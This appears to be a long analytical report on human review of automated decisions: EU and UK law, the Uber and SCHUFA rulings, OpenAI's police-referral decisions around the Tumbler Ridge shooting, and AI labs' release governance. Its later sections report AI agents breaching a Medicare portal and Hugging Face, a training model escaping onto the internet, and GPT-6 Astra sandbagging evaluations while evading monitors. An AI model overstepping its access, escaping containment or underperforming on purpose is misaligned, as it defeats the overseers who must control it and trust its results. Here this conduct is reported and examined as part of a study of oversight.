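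Companies that rely on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Under this procedure, a court can check facts that a company may legitimately keep from the customer, but the customer then has to trust the court's reading of them.

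The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), stresses that the explanation must allow the customer to understand and challenge the decision. But the explanation concerns the automated part, so CK could learn that her address lowered her score without learning whether anyone at the phone company considered her case. The right to an explanation also depends on Article 22. A company does not have to give one if it can show that a person really made the decision, which gives companies a reason to claim human involvement even when there was very little.

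### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a claim on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that employees on a specialist risk team investigated before deactivating anyone.

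A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not provided enough evidence that its employees made a real difference. For instance, Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had or that they had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. On the evidence it had, the court did not consider the human intervention "much more than a purely symbolic act".

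The two courts disagreed mainly about how much Uber had to prove. The appeal court was right to expect the evidence from Uber, because a driver cannot know how long an employee in another country spent on his file, while Uber can check its records and ask the employee. The court's approach resembles guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, under which a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

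The SCHUFA and Uber tests can lead to different results, because under SCHUFA a court examines how closely the outcome follows the score, while the Amsterdam court in the Uber case examined what the reviewers did. The difference matters when reviewers rarely override a tool but are usually right when they do. According to the World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, radiologists reading more than 32,000 scans overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases, or roughly 640, and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those.

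Those radiologists agreed with the machine about as often as lender A's staff agreed with a low score. But they looked at the scans themselves, so their agreement also reflected an independent opinion. If lender A's staff read every file with the same care and found that the score was usually right, the Amsterdam court might accept their involvement as genuine. The agency could still have made a decision under SCHUFA, because a low score would almost always lead to refusal. Rare overrides are therefore a reason to investigate a reviewer's work, but they do not prove that the review was nominal.

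### What the AI Act will require of reviewers

Article 22 prohibits some automated decisions but does not explain how to organise a good human review. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness and many used in recruitment. Its requirements apply whether or not the decision is solely automated.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that build the systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Providers are also expected to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which the article specifically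 mentions.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months.

If these articles had applied in the earlier cases, Allegheny's brief training of its screeners would have been hard to reconcile with a duty to train overseers. A regulator could have asked whether UnitedHealth's case managers, with their 1% target, had real authority to disagree with the estimate.

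However, the wording is vague where such disputes would arise. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or prohibits targets that penalise disagreement. A regulator might treat time as part of the "necessary support", but a deployer could argue that "support" covers only technical help. Green objects that people often cannot perform the oversight that laws assign to them. That objection also applies here, because a reviewer who is aware of automation bias may still succumb to it.

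Neither article applies yet to these high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products with their own EU safety rules. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted this change on 29 June 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, published while the dates were still a proposal, gave the official reason that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. Until December 2027, someone denied a loan because of a credit score has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

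### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. AK Europa's critical analysis, *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of circumstances in which companies may make them. A company could also have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it.

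That last change would have helped lender A. A lender has trouble claiming that automation is necessary if it could easily have a person assess each application. Under the proposal, having that option would no longer have counted against the lender.

Governments negotiating in the Council of the EU resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. Their first compromise text appeared to have dropped them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. A later text from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, stated in its preamble that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing of their data, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report in June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions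 proposed in an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) does not list a change to Article 22 among the GDPR amendments it summarises, though it may omit a smaller one. Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing Article 22, and the SCHUFA ruling based on it, therefore remain in force.

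### The British test

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote the rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. The Act thus spells out a version of the question that the Amsterdam court had to work out for itself.

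EU and British law differ more in the consequences than in the test. In the EU, a significant decision made solely by automated means is unlawful unless an exception applies. The British Act generally allows such decisions, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, the company must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

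A British lender therefore has less to gain from having an employee sign refusals without reading them. In the EU the signature might exempt the lender from a prohibition, while in Britain it would only exempt the lender from offering the safeguards. But British applicants also lose some protection, because a lender can automate the refusal first and involve a person only if the applicant objects. Many people who are wrongly refused will not object, as the UnitedHealth appeals suggest.

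The Act does not specify how much time, information or authority a reviewer needs, although ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. By contrast, the World Economic Forum article describes a Malaysian proposal for a right to review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, so they could still treat a credit score as only preparation for the lender's decision.

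### When the company cannot reconstruct the decision

All these rules assume that somebody can later find out how the decision was made. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article with Ana Jankov, objects that the organisation with the duty to explain often does not have the evidence. A lender may use software from one company that runs on another's servers and calls a model built by a third. The lender's records often show what went into the AI service and what came out, but not the model version, the instructions and documents the model received, the thresholds, or any later processing of the result.

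Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in April because her score is 48 and the cut-off is 50. When she complains in October, the lender enters the same data again and gets 57, because the supplier replaced the model in July. Nobody can tell from the new score whether the April score was a mistake or the new model weighs her income differently. An employee who wanted to explain the refusal honestly could say only that her score had been 48.

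The SCHUFA ruling places the duty on the agency that calculated the score, which is more likely to know how it was calculated. This works well when one company produces a score and another uses it. It helps less when several suppliers each control a setting that affected the result, because a court would first have to find out which of them made the decision.

Another reply is that a company should not benefit from its own poor records. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it cannot use complexity as an excuse, and Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not substantiate its claims about its reviewers. If missing evidence counts against the company, it has a reason to demand version records from its suppliers or to buy from someone else. A large bank can probably insist on such records, but a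 small lender may have to accept a supplier's standard contract. Even if a company is penalised for missing records, the applicant still doesn't learn why she was refused.

The AI Act should reduce the problem by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. But in OQ's case, five years passed between her complaint and the CJEU's answer, and a lender that deleted its logs after six months would have none left to show a court. The GDPR also limits how long organisations may store personal data, so lenders can't keep everything forever. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the records of each refusal for as long as the applicant can challenge it.

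The objection is much weaker for the human part of the decision. A lender may be unable to discover why a supplier's model produced a score of 48, but it can record, without the supplier's help, which employee handled the application, which documents they opened and why they agreed with the score. It also knows how many applications it gave that employee to decide in a day.

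## OpenAI: from an internal alert to notifying the authorities

In the Uber case, the judges doubted that employees had really examined the drivers' files. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employees did examine one user's messages in June 2025, and some reportedly wanted to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not alert the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself.

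Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority, more information or different powers. It is one way to exercise responsibility, and sometimes the only useful one, because the person who notices a danger often can't deal with it. OpenAI can close an account, but it can't visit a user's home, talk to her parents or find out whether she has a gun. The company faced another decision about telling outsiders in August 2026, when its staff discovered that one of its AI systems had entered an Australian government portal two months earlier.

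### What OpenAI confirms, and what others allege

OpenAI described how it handled the case in a letter dated 26 February 2026 from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer her to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

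Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her account, which the company found only after she was publicly named as the shooter. A ban without a referral can therefore mean that the company loses track of the user and the police never learn about her.

Reports of a disagreement inside the company come mainly from the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by the Indian newspaper Mint. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described gun violence, which employees took as a sign of possible real violence. They argued for alerting the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), people suing OpenAI also say that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

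Plaintiffs in thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 made the more serious claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators. They allege that its head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that one complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that political or public relations concerns play any role in such cases.

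| Claim | Who makes it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police | OpenAI | Confirmed |
| The shooter had a second account, which OpenAI found after the attack | OpenAI | Confirmed |
| Employees urged a referral and leaders refused | *Wall Street Journal*, from people familiar with the matter | The account did not meet the threshold |
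| Two reviewers found a credible threat | Plaintiffs | The account did not meet the threshold |
| The global affairs team overruled the investigators | Plaintiffs, on information and belief | Denied |
| Altman ratified the decision | Plaintiffs, on information and belief | Not addressed in the statement that NPR quoted |

British Columbia's government, which sued on 21 September, also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled staff. But the complaint relies on the whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province's claim therefore does not corroborate the newspaper's evidence.

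Kwon's denial is specific, and a false denial would be risky for the company during a lawsuit. But he is not a neutral witness, because he says the investigators and the legal department report to him. If he is right, the decision probably came from his own part of the company, though his statement does not identify who made it.

### How reviewers can read the same messages differently

OpenAI has worded its threshold in several ways. O'Leary's letter refers to "credible and imminent planning". An earlier public statement, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, allowed referrals when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's April 2026 policy, *Our commitment to community safety*, refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". All three require imminence, but looking for planning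 is different from assessing risk. A reviewer can search messages for evidence of a plan, such as a date or a weapon. Assessing risk means predicting what a person might do, and someone may be dangerous without having written down a plan.

Two reviewers can read the same messages carefully, apply the rule, and still disagree. In an invented example, a user spends four evenings describing, in the first person, a shooting at a real shopping centre. He mentions no date and does not say that he owns a gun. On the last evening he adds, "I can't stop thinking about this." One reviewer finds the risk credible because the place is real and the user keeps returning to it, and imminent because someone in that state might act any day. The other notes that people often write violent fiction and, seeing no mention of a date or of owning a gun, concludes that nothing is imminent.

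Van Rootselaar's messages may have raised a similar difficulty. *Mother Jones* reported that OpenAI had banned her for discussing an attack on a real, well-known shopping mall, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If so, the reviewers had a named target, but it was not the place she later attacked.

Reviewers can also agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack someone, *q* the chance that a police visit would prevent it, *B* the harm of an attack and *C* the harm of a needless visit. A referral does more good than harm on average if

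*p* × *q* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose both reviewers put *p* at 2% and consider an attack 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit. The first thinks police would stop one attack in ten, so the left side is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2, the right side is 0.98, and she refers the user. The second thinks police would stop only one in fifty, so the left side is 0.4, which is less than 0.98, and he doesn't refer the user. The word "credible" doesn't settle their disagreement because it doesn't specify a probability. A third reviewer who takes it to mean "more likely than not" would reject both calculations and refer hardly anyone.

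### Privacy, police visits and public safety

OpenAI's staff reportedly argued over these trade-offs in the summer of 2025. According to Mint, employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to discuss about ten cases and decide on criteria for referrals. The investigators wanted to report far more than the 15 to 30 cases the company typically referred each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, a view Altman reportedly shared. The company also said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

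The privacy argument has force, even after a massacre. People write to ChatGPT about anger and violent thoughts that they will never act on. If they expect OpenAI to tell the police, some will stop, including people whom the chatbot might have directed to a crisis line. The equation above leaves out this loss because it results from the policy as a whole, not from any one referral. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so even a rule that is rarely wrong could send police to many harmless people.

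The staff also discussed two teenagers. OpenAI had reported one, a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report the other, a boy in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and teachers for hours at a time. He had uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of his school, and ChatGPT reportedly played along. The uploads suggest he had a means and a target, so the decision not to report him may have depended on whether the threat seemed credible or imminent.

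Employees know of no violence by the boy since then, but that does not show the decision was right. If one user in twenty like him goes on to attack someone, a company that never reports such users will seem right nineteen times out of twenty. Likewise, the Tumbler Ridge shooting proves that Van Rootselaar was dangerous in February 2026, but not that a careful reviewer should have recognised the danger the previous June. To judge the reviewers fairly, an outsider would need to read the messages they read.

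A referral can lead to detention, as a case in Brazil shows. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was detained for 54 days and released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. OpenAI cites the case as a referral that helped, and the referral may have saved the boy's life.

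The farmer's lawyer says that the farmer is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies can matter a great deal, because a violent sentence that a user writes unprompted is stronger evidence of intent than the same sentence in a scene the chatbot helped develop. This is another hand-off, in which the police officer who receives the file depends on what OpenAI's staff chose to include.

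### New criteria and many more referrals

In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria "several months ago" with the help of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in the conversation, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning all three. She added that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. Her statement implies that the old criteria were at least part of the reason OpenAI did not tell the police about Van Rootselaar.

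If OpenAI changed the criteria several months before 26 February, it probably did so before the shooting. The letter does not mention reviewing earlier bans under the new criteria. A company that relaxes a rule because it was too strict has good reason to recheck cases it decided under the old one. Had staff done this in December 2025, for example, they might have found the account in time.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds at which software flags violent conversations. The April policy describes the full process, which starts when software flags an account. Trained staff then read the messages in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation using structured criteria. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk, the company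 notifies the police.

The policy doesn't specify which role makes the final decision or who may overrule a recommendation, and it sets no deadline. It thus gives the duty to the company as a whole, and the dispute about Lehane is partly about who held it. Banned users can appeal, but the policy offers no similar route to a reviewer who thinks leaders were wrong to reject a referral. Employees who felt that way about Tumbler Ridge eventually spoke to a newspaper.

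On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September. At the earlier reported rate of 15 to 30 a year, it would have made about four to eight in a quarter, so the new figure is at least 25 times as high. The two figures may not be comparable, because the older one comes from people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* and the newer one from the company, and they may count different things. One of the two news stories OpenAI linked as examples is about cyberstalking. User growth would also raise the total.

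Even a reliable count of referrals would not show that OpenAI's judgement had improved. Suppose that 5,000 accounts reach the investigators in a quarter and that 40 of the users would otherwise attack someone. One company studies each case and refers 200 users, including 30 of the 40. Another company, worried about lawsuits, refers 200 users whose messages mention a school, including five of the 40. Both can announce 200 referrals, but the second has done only slightly better than picking 200 accounts at random, which would find one or two, and has sent police to 195 people who posed no threat.

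The lawsuits also changed OpenAI's incentives. A needless referral mostly burdens the user and the police, while a missed one can now do OpenAI serious legal and reputational damage. Those incentives would probably lead a company to refer more people even if its reviewers had become no better at recognising danger.

To assess the reviewers, outsiders would need to know what happened after each referral. They would also need to follow up on a random sample of the users OpenAI chose not to refer. Without that sample, they couldn't estimate how many threats the reviewers missed, just as they can't estimate UnitedHealth's wrongful denials from appeals alone. The results would still be hard to interpret, because if police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or the person may have been harmless.

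OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and is to cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts, and that it did not say in its October post how many arrests or charges followed the 200 referrals.

The same post announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). An automatic ending can stop a harmful exchange faster than any employee could. But it could also cut off messages that would have persuaded a reviewer to call the police, so its value depends partly on whether somebody reads the conversations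 the software ends.

### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and thirty people who had been at the school sued in September. By November, 41 lawsuits were before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in federal court in San Francisco. The local school district is also a plaintiff. British Columbia accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby also blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

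In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases. Its lawyers argue that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with a chatbot, and that product liability law does not apply because ChatGPT is an online service, not a tangible product. They also deny that the company had any duty to warn the police. California law can require psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient has threatened, but the lawyers point out that neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They add that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

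That last point matters less because the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have told the police about the user, not that it should have warned the school. Officers could have visited her without knowing where she might attack, but without that information it is less certain that a visit would have prevented the shooting.

OpenAI can consistently have a policy of notifying the police and deny a legal duty to do so, because a company can assign itself a responsibility that the law does not impose. But if the judge accepts that OpenAI has no such duty, the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and people harmed by a failure to follow it may have nowhere to bring a complaint. If she rejects the argument, other AI companies will have a reason to report more users, including many who are harmless. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that incidents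 like this one show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

The parties also disagree about where to hold the trial. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, and Corley scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December. The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

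OpenAI also tried to keep the logs secret, arguing that publishing them could harm the Canadian police investigation. According to Global News, a judge has ordered their release on 8 December 2026, with certain names and instructions for making weapons removed. Readers will then be able to judge how credible and imminent the danger looked. The plaintiffs need the review records to find out who recommended a referral and who refused it, because the logs do not contain that information.

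OpenAI is also resisting British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who asked the company in February for information about its policies and the shooter's interactions with its applications. OpenAI did not comply, and the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour, so it may not establish why nobody called the police.

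### The Medicare portal

The second case involves an AI agent, a system that works through a task by taking actions such as opening web pages. On 18 June 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent did not access personal health records or other sensitive data.

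OpenAI learned of this in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Staff were reviewing other incidents because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, in July. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September, and Kwon apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October.

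The Australian government therefore waited 84 days for the news, in two different stages. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody at the company knew about the access for at least the first 44 days, until the start of August, so nobody could decide whether to report it. Responsibility for that period lies with the people who decided what the agent could reach and how closely to monitor it. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

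Staff sent the email between 10 and 40 days after they found the access, depending on when in August they found it. Kwon said the company first "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers, he replied that staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Neither answer identifies who decided to wait, or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for telling the Australians sooner.

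A company that reports every odd entry in its records without checking first will raise false alarms, and the recipients may begin to ignore it. But Services Australia did not need a full explanation to act. With a date and the name of the portal, its staff could have searched their own records, closed the gap and checked whether anything had changed. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, so the agency could not take these steps until it arrived.

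OpenAI now requires staff to notify the affected organisation immediately, even if they do not yet fully understand what happened. As an example, Kwon said that in the week before the hearing the company told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but it is only one case, from a time when the company was already under intense scrutiny. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025.

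Nearly all public information about who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI. Australia's government set up a taskforce to investigate and began examining whether the access broke Australian law. Investigators can check OpenAI's dates for the access against the portal's records, but only OpenAI's internal messages would show when its staff first understood what the agent had done.

### Predicting a harm and reporting one

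At Tumbler Ridge, people reviewed the case months before the harm and decided not to escalate it, so a better reviewer could have changed the outcome. In the Medicare case, the agent acted first, and staff exercised judgement only after they discovered what had happened. Requiring human review would have made no difference on 18 June unless someone had been watching the agent or it had needed permission to proceed. Staff needed to monitor the agent better and then send their email sooner.

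The two decisions also called for different standards of certainty. Reviewers in June 2025 had to predict what a person might do, and a mistaken referral could have brought police to the home of a frightened teenager. Staff in August 2026 were dealing with something that had already happened, and a mistaken email would have taken a few technicians some time to check. The equation above implies that even a slight chance of a breach justifies a message when *C* is that small. OpenAI still wanted to understand more of the facts before it sent one.

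The company also had more to lose from reporting the breach in the Medicare case, because doing so exposed its own failure. Reporting Van Rootselaar would have exposed a customer's private messages. There is no evidence that embarrassment caused the delay, but an organisation shouldn't be the only judge of when to disclose its own mistakes.

Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome it. Such a law can set a deadline that runs from discovery, as the GDPR does by giving organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator. A similar law for threats of violence would be harder to write because it would have to define what counts as a credible danger, which OpenAI's own staff reportedly disagreed about.

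## AI laboratories: from test results to a release decision

OpenAI's staff had to respond to a single user at Tumbler Ridge and a single breach in the Medicare case. When an AI laboratory releases a model, it is deciding about millions of future uses, and it relies mainly on tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each published rules for turning test results into a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. Both concentrate on the most severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

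### Who tests, recommends and decides

At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests on a new model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached one of two levels. "High" means that the model significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means that it could create an unprecedented one. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes the planned protections, how well they work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, studies both reports and can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the protections inadequate.

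Anthropic's central document is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and explains whether the company thinks their benefits justify the risks. Anthropic can release an ordinary upgrade before a Risk Report covers it, but must publish a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

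| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and drafting | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Internal experts |
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Comments from colleagues and usually from outsiders |
| Decision | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Power above them | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports |
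| Objections | Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework | Any employee can do so, anonymously if they wish |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member.

OpenAI's advisory group cannot block or "filibuster" a release, because the company's leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A chair who keeps advising against releases therefore relies on the person whose plans that advice delays to reappoint them. This arrangement does avoid the problem of many hands by making one role responsible for accepting the remaining risk. But the chief executive may designate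 someone else to fill that role, and OpenAI does not promise to publish that person's name.

It is also unclear how many decisions reach the group. Under the 2025 framework, it reviews every release in scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release, but says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This may be loose wording. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a related dispute in which the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

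OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. It commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. It assigns legal compliance to one OpenAI company in the United States and another in Ireland, but refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for an account of who decides on a release.

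### AI systems in the chain of evidence

The people in the table increasingly judge evidence that AI systems helped to produce. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the company's first model whose training was supervised to a significant degree by other models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments where it trains new models. If they fail, their failure is evidence that the environment is secure.

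Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI monitors models during training and tests. Software first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. When an executive hears that monitoring found few serious incidents, that finding therefore depends on which incidents the AI systems escalated.

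OpenAI has good reasons to work this way. Its models produce far more text than employees could read, and software can work quickly. On 20 September, a model in training found a way onto the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The control reduces the time needed to carry out the instruction, but someone still has to decide to give it.

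OpenAI also replayed the activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. In the replay, the new system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, and the next one may look different. The monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so there will be pressure to cut back on it.

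Anthropic has used its own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude leads. These ratings matter because the company's strictest commitments begin when AI can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up progress. If Claude underrated its own contribution, that point would seem further off than it was. The ratings would not settle the question alone, because Anthropic also defines the threshold by other measures, such as a doubling in the rate of progress. In its policy, Anthropic warns developers who reach this stage to consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it.

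### What a signature can cover

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory runs 10,000 test conversations and has an AI grader look for cases where the model exceeded its instructions. The grader flags 120, and employees read all of them and confirm 100. The report to the chief executive gives a violation rate of 1%. The executive can check the 100 confirmed cases, but the 9,880 conversations the grader didn't flag are harder to check. If 1% of those contain violations the grader missed, there are about 99 more violations, and the true rate is about 2%.

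Employees could read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, the same check that UnitedHealth's uncontested denials would need. But finding no violations in 300 of them would give 95% confidence only that violations make up no more than about 1% of the unflagged conversations, which would not rule out the 99. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 conversations with no violations, or 250 hours of reading at five minutes each.

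Planting known violations and counting how many the grader catches takes less work. If it catches 180 out of 200, it misses about 10%, which raises the estimated total from the 100 confirmed cases to about 111. OpenAI's framework proposes a similar test for its monitors, in which testers pretend to be a misbehaving agent or train one. The estimate depends on how realistic the planted cases are, and a capable model may hide its violations better than the testers do.

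Neither method helps if the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected.

A chief executive cannot do much of this checking personally, but can ask who chose the tests, how often people disagreed with the grader, and whether a second team got the same result. The answers may still come from a summary that omits some of the testers' caveats. Approving a release on this basis can be responsible, but the executive is mostly trusting the people and systems that produced and summarized the results.

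### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

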